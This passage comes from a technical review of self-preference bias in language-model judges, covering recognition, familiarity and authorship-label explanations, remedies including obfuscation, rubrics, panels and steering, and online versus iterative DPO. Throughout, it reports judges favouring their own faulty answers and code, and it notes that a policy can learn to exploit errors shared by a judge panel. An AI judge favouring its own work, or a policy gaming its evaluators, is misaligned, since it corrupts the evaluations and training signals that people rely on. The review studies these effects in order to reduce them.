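The results also depend on quality scores from two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.658 and differed by an average of 0.54 points for the same answer, twice the gap allowed between "equal" answers. The tables list 1,004 equal pairs for Llama-3.2-3B, more than half of the 1,900 possible with 19 other models and 100 prompts. It seems unlikely that such a small model matched much larger ones that often.

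The researchers made two checks. In the first, three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, most of which were chosen to be close. In the second, the researchers varied the allowed gap from 0 to 0.75 points, and LongCat's bias stayed between 33.6 and 26.6 points and Claude's between −19.6 and −22.8. These checks make random scoring error a less likely explanation, but they do not make a preference shared by the two scoring models any less likely. LongCat may be right to choose its own answers if both scoring models underrate something it does well, and Claude may be right to reject its own if both overrate them.

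The breakdown by type of task is unusable. For text generation, one table gives Qwen3-235B Thinking a bias of 0.86 and another gives 0.336.

### Reasoning and other remedies

Chen, Wei and colleagues had five of their judges reason before giving a verdict. The harmful rate fell for every judge on all three benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-32B, it fell from 71.0% to 56.2% on MATH500 and from 50.2% to 30.1% on MBPP+. Versions of the same models trained on the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had even lower rates in all 15 comparisons. The 32B Qwen version's rate was 34.6% on MATH500 and 5.4% on MBPP+. These versions judged their own answers, which differed from the original models' answers, so the further drop may not come from reasoning alone.

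A lower harmful rate may mean only that the judge spots more errors, whichever model made them. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control and call the results inconsistent. In their tables, reasoning reduced the surplus in 11 of 15 cases, including all five on MMLU. But on MATH500 the surplus rose for three of the five judges, and for Qwen2.5-14B it went from −2.8 to 18.4 points. The tests with and without reasoning covered very different numbers of wrong answers, so the comparison is rough. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes slightly increased the bias on equal pairs.

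*Beyond the Surface* tested two other changes. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, which reduced the DBG score of the pre-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. They also fine-tuned the pre-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations. Against each other, the resulting models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the standard assistant versions. Both results suggest that differences in style contribute to the bias, but neither experiment used the control for weak judging.

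The study of equal pairs tested a prompt that told the judge to compare the answers on five criteria before deciding. The prompt reduced bias by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, but more than half of the reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The prompt still required a single letter as output, so the judges never wrote down their choice on each criterion.

### The size of the bias and its relation to capability

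The studies appear to disagree about how capability affects self-preference because they measure different things. Stronger models choose their own answers more often, largely because those answers are more often better. The net number of extra wins they give themselves, compared with an independent panel's verdicts, is smaller because weak judges guess and so give themselves far too many wins. But when a judge's own answer is worse, authorship tends to affect the verdict more if the judge is stronger. Within the Qwen2.5 family, this pattern holds after the control is applied on maths, general knowledge and open-ended prompts. It is much less regular for the Llama and Gemma judges.

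It does not extend to capable models in general. Some of the newer judges tested on equal pairs are strong models with large biases, either for or against their own answers. The direction can also change between studies of the same model. Llama-3.3-70B had a surplus of 23.3 points in its own favour on MMLU but a bias of 15.1 points against itself on equal AlpacaEval answers. The tasks, opponents and standards of quality all differ, so a single self-preference score for a model means little outside the test that produced it.

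Where the control is available, self-preference typically has a small effect, about 5 points, though it reaches 10 to 23 points for several of the larger judges. These figures apply only to comparisons that the judge should lose. Suppose a judge with Qwen2.5-72B's figures on MATH500 should lose 20 of every 100 comparisons. It would vote for its own answer in about 11 of those 20. About 7 of those 11 votes would have gone to another model's wrong answer too, so self-preference would account for the other 4.

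## Why judges favour their own text and what reduces it

Some judges favour their own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers, even after researchers account for weak judging ability. A judge could do this because it recognises its own writing, finds that kind of writing familiar, is named as the author in the prompt, or agrees with what the answer says. The right remedy depends on the cause. For example, removing the author's name doesn't help when the judge is repeating its own mistake.

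### Self-recognition

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7B version of Llama 2 summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news collections. The researchers then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, while Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its summaries only from human ones.

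The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries. Recognition rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with it. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. Recognition and self-preference followed the same linear relationship in these copies.

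Panickssery and colleagues count that as support for their hypothesis, but if training on vowel counts moves recognition and preference together, some third factor may drive both. Position bias is one candidate. The scores average both presentation orders, so a model that always picks the first summary gets 0.5 on both questions. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 reversed 89% of its preferences when the summaries were swapped, and any training that weakened this bias would let both scores move away from 0.5. The two questions are also similar and take the same answers, "1" or "2", so a model that has learned to pick its own summary in reply to one may do the same in reply to the other.

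Preference could also influence recognition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research by Davidson and colleagues in which models, asked to find their own answer, picked whichever answer seemed best. The fine-tuning experiment shows that recognition and preference are linked and that training can shift both but, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge, it does not establish that recognition causes the preference.

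Many models do badly when asked directly who wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models rarely claimed any text as their own, and their guesses about which of ten models had written a sample were close to chance. A model may still process its own text differently. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured entropy, the uncertainty in a model's next-token predictions. Entropy was lower when a model read its own text than when it read another model's, even when the researchers had told every model to write as a pirate.

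### Familiarity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed an explanation that requires no recognition at all. A judge may favour any text that it would have been likely to write. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the judge assigns to the text's n successive tokens. Suppose a judge assigns the four words in "Air scatters blue light" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The product is 0.036 and the perplexity is about 2.3. Replacing "scatters" with "strews", which has a probability of only 0.002, raises the perplexity to 9.1, although the meaning hardly changes.

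Wataoka and colleagues tested eight models as judges on 33,000 Chatbot Arena dialogues, each with two responses and a human vote. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The researchers then grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses. Four of the six open models favoured the lower-perplexity response more strongly than people did. When the perplexity difference was the same, these four treated their own responses much like other models' responses. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so familiarity alone could produce self-preference.

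The familiarity test left out GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because its perplexities were unavailable. The six models tested were from 2023 and had 7 to 13 billion parameters. The test also measured perplexity without varying it, so the judges may have preferred predictable text because it was clearer or more fluent rather than familiar.

Later evidence suggests a smaller role for familiarity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity, which would explain at most 16% of the variation in preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) compared outputs with similar perplexity. Among the most familiar quarter of outputs, judges were still 48% more likely to pass their own faulty code than faulty code from unrelated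 models. For medical answers, the difference was only 3%.

Familiarity may nevertheless matter most in on-policy training. When a policy judges only its own samples, recognising its own writing gives it no basis for choosing between them. The samples still differ in perplexity, so a preference for familiar, low-perplexity text would favour the policy's most typical response.

### Belief about authorship

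A judge may also react to being told who wrote a response. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from writing style by using material that no judge had written. Ten models each chose 20 items from a pool of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as an event or a character, and repeated this 30 times. A simple classifier identified the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The same models then scored the sets from 1 to 7 for originality, depth, coherence and whether the story was worth telling.

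Without labels, self-preference almost vanished. Judges favoured their own sets by 0.18 points after statistical adjustment for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. Two judges gave nearly every set the same scores, and excluding them reduced the advantage to 0.003. Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own choices should be the most familiar to it. But the experiment does not really test perplexity, because choosing the same ingredients differs from writing predictable sentences.

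For the second experiment, the researchers matched 40 pairs of sets per judge, one its own and one another model's, that the judge had scored almost equally. They showed each set once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Half the labels were therefore false. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the true author made no significant difference. The table shows how far each label moved a judge's scores from its unlabelled ones:

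| Judge | "Own" label | "Other" label |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02* |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02* | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

*Not statistically significant.

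Six judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's. Of the others, Claude and DeepSeek only rewarded the "own" label, GPT-5.5 only penalised the "other" label, and Llama lowered its scores under both. In a repeat with full research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

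Showing judges the real model names slightly reduced self-preference in a medical study. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank all eight answers to each. With names hidden, every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by an average of 1.22 positions. The gap was 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. On 200 of the questions, showing the names reduced the average gap from 1.24 to 1.15.

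The contrast may arise because a judge does not connect a name like "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself, whereas "your own selection" clearly refers to it. Names also carry reputations, and Chae and colleagues cite an experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. Ansari and colleagues found that a judge can strongly favour its own answers even without labels. Their measure does not show why, since a model that values detailed references will both write them and rank them highly. Doctors' rankings, which could show which judges were right, are not yet available.

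### Disguising the author

If judges favour their own text because they recognise it, disguising the text should reduce the preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words. Each model chose an answer and gave a reason. The judges then compared pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the judge's own answer was wrong, a separate Llama model replaced two words of the judge's reasoning with synonyms.

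That small edit made judges more likely to choose the correct answer. These are the results for four of the nine judges:

| Judge | Chose correctly when its own answer was wrong | Recognised its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |

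Lower quality does not seem to explain the change. Human raters found the edited and original answers equally good, and the same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer. Recognition does not fully explain it either, because Mistral improved the most of any judge in the table but hardly ever recognised its own text. All four judges still chose their own wrong answers between 36% and 69% of the time.

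The edit can do harm when the judge's own answer is correct. Across all cases, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by up to 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

Mahbub and Feng found that harmful self-preference increased when the judge paraphrased its competitor's answer, which put both answers in the judge's own style. They had expected this more thorough disguise to work better. Their explanation is that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which was its own wrong answer. The paraphrasing may also have weakened the correct answer, because the judge disagreed with what it was rewriting.

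A further test paired each answer with the other model's reasoning. The three stronger judges were more willing to accept the correct answer when it came with their own reasoning, so style still had some influence. The effect of agreeing with the content is harder to remove, because a judge needs some belief about the right answer to judge at all.

This may be why a common style did help on the open-ended prompts that Chen and colleagues used in *Beyond the Surface*. Those prompts had no single correct answer to disagree about, so style probably accounted for more of the bias. Code falls in between. Mahbub and Feng had another model restyle programs without changing what they did. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own incorrect programs with GPT-4o's, restyling raised its accuracy from 39% to 50%, but Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy stayed at 37%.

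### What a new prompt can do

The simplest remedies change only the judge's instructions. A developer can remove phrases such as "your response", which should prevent the label effect but leaves any preference for the text itself. Asking the judge to reason first has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias somewhat by having judges consider separate criteria. Warning the judge may not help, since in an experiment described below, a reminder about self-preference corrected none of its unjustified votes for itself.

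Rubrics with yes-or-no criteria looked more promising because they replace an overall impression with narrow questions. Pombal and colleagues tested them on tasks where a program could check every verdict. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with thousands of tests. Twelve judges had to decide whether each response met each criterion. The measure of bias is a ratio:

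ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

If a judge passes 6% of its own failures and 3% of other models' failures, its ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means it passes both at the same rate. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but close to 1 for the two larger Gemma 3 models. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, though most of the differences could be due to chance.

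GPT-5's ratio is large partly because its denominator is small. Its verdicts on LiveCodeBench were 97% accurate, so it rarely passed other models' faulty code. Its own failures also tended to occur on harder problems. When the researchers compared outputs of similar difficulty, the ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next. GPT-5 repeating its own mistakes when judging, rather than favouring its own text, could account for much of this.

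Subjective criteria leave more room for bias. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written rubrics, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel did, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself nearly 11 points higher. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were especially prone to this bias, as were negative criteria, which deduct points for faults. Ansari and colleagues found that a rubric made little difference to self-preference in rankings, with judges favouring themselves by 1.22 positions when given five scoring criteria and by 1.26 when given none.

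Rubrics still have an advantage for preference labelling. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two responses directly than when they checked criteria one by one. Scoring each response on its own without the rubric did about as well, so the benefit may come from putting the judge's own response and the other response in separate prompts.

### What other judges can add

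A panel replaces one judge's verdict with a majority vote. Pombal and colleagues combined the largest judges from five model families and calculated the same ratio for each member's code:

| Author of the code | Ratio when judging itself | Ratio with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

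Only one vote in five came from the model that wrote the text, so the remaining ratio of 4.2 for GPT-5 is probably due more to subtle faults than to favouritism. On IFEval, using the panel made no statistically significant difference for any member.

Panels work best when their members make different mistakes. To test whether judges do, the researchers examined criteria that every model's response had failed, where any shared "pass" verdict must be a shared error. Agreement beyond chance was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench, where 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote cannot remove errors that most of the panel shares, and a policy trained against the panel can learn to exploit them.

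The advice on choosing panel members is less well supported. Pombal and colleagues conclude that accurate judges reduce the bias most, but their regression predicts the average bias of individual members, not the bias of the panel's vote. It also links higher accuracy with more self-preference.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight on responses that have low perplexity under that judge's model. This would target familiarity directly, but they did not test it, and it requires access to each judge's token probabilities.

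Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, use a panel to correct its own members, without human labels. Their method, Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, starts from Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by

K · (r − p)

where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the win probability implied by the current ratings, and K sets the size of the step. If K is 32 and two models have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points. UDA uses a small neural network to adjust K and r for every comparison. Its inputs describe the two answers and how closely each resembles the judge's own answer to the same prompt. If the judge votes for an answer much like its own, the network might reduce r to 0.7 and K to 20, so that the winner gains only 4 points.

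The network is trained to pull each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges. Before correction, judges rated themselves between 21% below and 56% above the average rating they received from the others. After correction, the range was 15% below to 4% above. That improvement is partly an automatic result of the training. Agreement with people is better evidence, and on 100 new prompts the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

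Zhang and colleagues note that the method would preserve, and might reinforce, any bias shared by most of the judges, such as a preference for long answers. It can also make an unusually good judge worse by making it more like the others. They tested the method on ratings of whole models, so its value for individual preference pairs is unknown.

### What access to the weights allows

A developer who runs the judge can change its internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes research by Ackerman and colleagues that found a direction linked to authorship in Llama-3-8B's activations. Shifting the activations along this direction made the model claim or deny having written a text.

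Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, applied this approach, known as steering, to self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and the majority vote of three other models decided which was better. The researchers built one steering vector by averaging the difference between activations in biased and unbiased verdicts, and another by optimising it directly. They also fine-tuned the judge with DPO. The table gives the share of verdicts that each method reversed when the prompt for building the vectors hid authorship:

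| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| DPO fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

An ideal method would reverse every verdict in the first column and none in the other two. The averaged vector mostly made the judge vote for GPT-3.5, whether or not GPT-3.5 deserved to win. The optimised vector overturned about half of the judge's correct verdicts. DPO fixed fewer errors but wrongly reversed far fewer verdicts, so it is more useful for labelling. However, the researchers describe training it on all the examples of each kind, which may make its results look better than they are. Developers who can only reach a judge through a company's interface usually cannot edit its activations.

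## Iterative DPO on the model's own fresh responses

Iterative DPO is the simplest way to train a policy on a judge's verdicts with on-policy data. It repeats ordinary DPO in rounds, each using new pairs sampled from the latest policy. Researchers also use it as a baseline for more elaborate self-play methods, as Wu and colleagues did for SPPO.

### The algorithm

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe a standard version. It starts with a fine-tuned model π₀ and an annotator, and round t has six steps:

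1. Draw a set of prompts.
2. Sample K responses to each prompt from the current policy πₜ.
3. Have the annotator score or compare the responses.
4. Keep the best response to each prompt as chosen and the worst as rejected.
5. Train πₜ on these pairs with the DPO loss, which gives πₜ₊₁.
6. Return to step 1 with πₜ₊₁ as the policy.

Zhang and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and ran three rounds, each on a different third of 4,700 prompts. In each round, a trained reward model therefore scored about 12,500 responses to produce about 1,570 pairs. A prompted judge can also do this scoring.

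Prompts can be reused across rounds. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained a chat model on the same 1,000 prompts about 47 times. The preference pairs still changed because the policy gave different responses on each pass.

The choice of reference model matters more than it may seem. If the developer keeps π₀ as the reference, every round aims at the same policy, which is π₀ reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the score implied by the annotator's preferences. If the reference moves to πₜ at the start of each round, the reweighting accumulates. After T rounds with an exact solution each time, the result is

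π_T(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(T · r(x, y) / β)

If the reference is updated to the latest policy before each round, three rounds have the same effect as a single round with β divided by three. Suppose the policy starts with two equally likely responses, β is 0.1, and the annotator's scores for them differ by 0.1. With a fixed reference, the favoured response reaches a probability of 73%, however many rounds there are. With a moving reference, it reaches 95% after three rounds, even if the annotator favoured the wrong response.

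Keeping the reference model fixed can also harm training. When Lanchantin and colleagues did this on maths problems, the policy's responses sometimes collapsed to very short ones and its accuracy fell.

### Labelling at every update

A round can be as short as a single update, as in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the original study of online AI feedback (OAIF). At each update, the policy, PaLM 2-XS, generated two responses to each of 128 prompts. A much larger model, PaLM 2-L, was prompted to compare each pair in both orders, and its average score determined the label. The policy then took one DPO step and generated new responses for the next update. The reference model stayed fixed.

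Human raters compared the OAIF model with an offline DPO model trained on existing human preference data. On summarisation, they preferred the OAIF model 64% of the time and the offline model 8% of the time, and called the rest ties. The figures were 59% and 20% for helpful dialogue, and 60% and 4% for harmless dialogue. The OAIF model wrote longer summaries, but raters still scored it higher among summaries of similar length.

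This comparison changed two things at once, since OAIF had both fresh responses and a different annotator. Guo and colleagues then varied the size of the annotator on the summarisation task. Gemini Pro was the evaluator for these win rates:

| Annotator for online DPO | Against the starting model | Against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, same size as the policy | 82.3% | 35.8% | 50.4% |
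| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 87.5% |

When the annotator was the same size as the policy, online DPO improved on the starting model but lost to offline DPO nearly two times in three, so fresh responses did not make up for weaker labels. Human raters found a smaller difference, scoring online DPO 3.41 out of 5 and offline DPO 3.46. On helpful dialogue, however, a PaLM 2-S policy trained online with labels from the smaller PaLM 2-XS beat offline DPO 59% of the time.

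Sharma (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, gives another reason to look at the annotator first. Developers often fine-tuned a model on answers from a weaker teacher, such as GPT-3.5, and then used feedback from GPT-4 for reinforcement learning. Nearly all the improvement from reinforcement learning came from GPT-4 being stronger than the teacher. Fine-tuning directly on GPT-4's answers worked better than the existing feedback pipelines.

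The kind of annotator matters as well as its size. When Guo and colleagues replaced the prompted judge with a fixed reward model, the resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the original OAIF policy. They suspect that the reward model became stale, a problem Lee and colleagues described. A developer can also change a prompted judge's preferences by rewriting its instructions. When the prompt asked for helpful and very short answers, average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.26. A policy that follows the judge's stated preferences this closely will probably also pick up its unstated ones.

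Labelling at every update requires many queries to the judge. Guo and colleagues saw a change in behaviour after about 2,000 updates, which required 256,000 pairs and, because the judge compared each pair in both orders, 512,000 queries. Self-rewarding models need no separate annotator because the policy labels its own responses.

### Why fresh responses might help

The blue-sky example illustrates Kim and colleagues' coverage argument. Once the first round has trained a policy not to ramble about rainbows, the old pairs provide little further training signal. If the policy now tells the story about the sea, and no old pair includes it, the annotator will see that story only in new samples.

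Another reason is that DPO tends to make both responses in a pair less likely. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 1 and that of the rejected response by 3. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598, but the policy is now only 37% as likely to give the chosen response as before. The lost probability goes to other responses. Fresh sampling does not prevent this, but any bad responses that gain probability are likely to appear among the next candidates, where the annotator can reject them.

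In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined both ideas in a simulation. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human annotators, both to label the original dataset and to evaluate the trained policies. They trained the offline policy directly on the labelled pairs. For the online policy, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label fresh responses. Most of the policies had 770 million parameters. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that penalises any departure from a target gap instead of always rewarding a wider one.

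Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. It used no additional preference labels from the large model, so its advantage came from how it used the same information.

To test whether better coverage explained the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them. On most datasets this policy did little better than ordinary offline training, although on Chatbot Arena data it came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. A pair seems to be most useful while the policy still gives responses like the ones in it.

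Response quality did not explain the gap either. Pairs generated by the final online policy were much better than the originals but improved the offline learner only slightly. Pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked better.

The probability of the dataset's winning responses fell in every type of run, and most in offline training. The offline policies learned to tell the dataset's winning responses from its losing ones with 60% to 70% accuracy, but greater accuracy did not lead to better responses. The fall in probability is less of a concern for online policies, since they were moving towards newer responses that the preference model had preferred.

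These models were small by current standards. When Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and offline training narrowed but did not close.

### How fresh the responses need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the delay directly, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They generated responses with one copy of the model and trained another, copying the trained weights to the generator after every s updates. With s = 1, every response came from the current policy. In offline training, the generator kept its initial weights throughout, so even the offline pairs came from the starting policy. Every chat run used the same annotator, an 8B reward model called Athene-RM. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of freshness than the comparison in the OAIF study.

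For maths, a program checked the final answers, and each pair combined a correct response with an incorrect one. The table shows separate training runs for maths and chat. GPT-4 Turbo was the evaluator for AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts:

| Updates between refreshes | Maths runs: Math500 accuracy | Chat runs: AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Chat runs: Arena-Hard |
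|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Never refreshed (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9% | Too unstable | Too unstable |
| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| 5 | Not tested | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| 1 (fully online) | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |

On maths, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. Lanchantin and colleagues draw the same conclusion for chat, with shorter delays, and the AlpacaEval results broadly support this. The Arena-Hard results support it less well. A delay of 5 updates barely lowered the score, but a delay of 10 lowered it by more than 7 points, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

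Refreshing the responses only occasionally lets the policy generate responses to all the prompts for the next several updates in parallel, and lets the annotator label them without holding up training.

The fully online chat model's scores rose sharply on both chat benchmarks, but its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Its responses also grew longer, because the reward model favoured longer responses. Lanchantin and colleagues limited this effect by choosing which version of the model to keep based on its reward divided by response length. Training on chat and maths together avoided the loss in accuracy and gave a Math500 score of 57.3%.

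### When borrowed responses work better

A policy whose own responses are poor may have little to learn from them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, ran two rounds of DPO with every combination of borrowed and fresh responses. The borrowed ones came from UltraFeedback. PairRM labelled both kinds, so the annotator did not change. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

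| First round → second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Borrowed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Borrowed → borrowed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Borrowed → fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh → borrowed | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh → fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3, which had already been through preference training, did better with fresh responses than with borrowed ones every time. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, gained more than twice as much from borrowed responses as from fresh ones in the first round, but far more from fresh ones in the second. Phi-2 did slightly better with borrowed responses throughout, but the differences are about one point on 805 prompts and could be due to chance.

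Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. A weak policy first needs varied examples of what the annotator likes, because it would seldom produce such responses itself. Once it can produce good responses, quality matters more than variety. They tested this by training Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses added 5.4 points and UltraFeedback added 12.7. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round added 8.6 points with the Llama-3 responses, 3.0 with UltraFeedback and 12.5 with Zephyr's own responses. Fresh samples therefore still had an advantage over good responses from another model.

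The study also suggests having the annotator compare the policy's responses with the borrowed ones, then training on whichever kind wins more often. This rule picked the more effective data for eight of the nine starting points in the table, all except Zephyr after one round on its own responses. Because the rule depends on the annotator, a judge biased toward the policy's style would lead developers to use fresh responses too early.

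*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the quality of the chosen response matters most, wherever it comes from. The researchers used a 27B reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained an 8B model on different combinations. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% regardless of the quality of the rejected response.

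They also considered a mixed approach, in which a stronger model writes the chosen responses in advance and the policy supplies fresh rejected ones. At the start of training, when the policy is close to the reference, a DPO step is roughly proportional to

∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)

If y⁻ is a random sample from the policy, the second term averages to zero, because probabilities must add up to one and training cannot make all of the policy's typical responses less likely at once. This leaves ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a mild penalty for moving away from the reference. Consistent with this, the mixed approach and plain fine-tuning had similar win rates in the experiments, at 37.6% and 35.8% on UltraFeedback and 19.0% and 18.7% on a smaller dataset.

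The argument does not apply to standard iterative DPO, where the rejected response is not random because the annotator picks the worst of several samples. But it shows that fresh rejected responses have little value unless an annotator selects them.

Pan and colleagues also replaced part of a borrowed dataset with pairs containing on-policy responses. Replacing 10% of the dataset raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Replacing 20% brought no further gain in either case.

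These results are hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that better responses barely helped an offline learner, though the models, losses and datasets all differ. Both responses in the pairs from the final online policy were also good, so the offline learner had less contrast to learn from. The Zephyr results also suggest that high-quality responses may help only when the policy is ready for them.

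### How much the annotator contributes

A September 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues casts doubt on whether fresh responses account for all of iterative DPO's gains. They gave offline and iterative DPO the same labelled dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Offline DPO trained Pythia 2.8B directly on the dataset. Iterative DPO first used the dataset to train a reward model of the same size, which then labelled fresh responses. A separate reward model based on Mistral 7B supplied the original labels and evaluated the results.

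Zhang and colleagues suspected that much of the benefit came from having a separate reward model. Their reward model matched the true preference probabilities better than the scores implied by a DPO policy did, and it was better at picking the best and worst of several responses. They therefore added a third method, DP3O, which uses the reward model without any fresh sampling. It trains the policy on the original pairs but uses the reward model's probabilities to soften the labels. A pair that the reward model rates at 0.55 to 0.45 has much less influence than one it rates at 0.95 to 0.05.

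The researchers also reversed some of the original labels at random. The win rates are averages over two sets of opposing responses:

| Method | Original labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% | |
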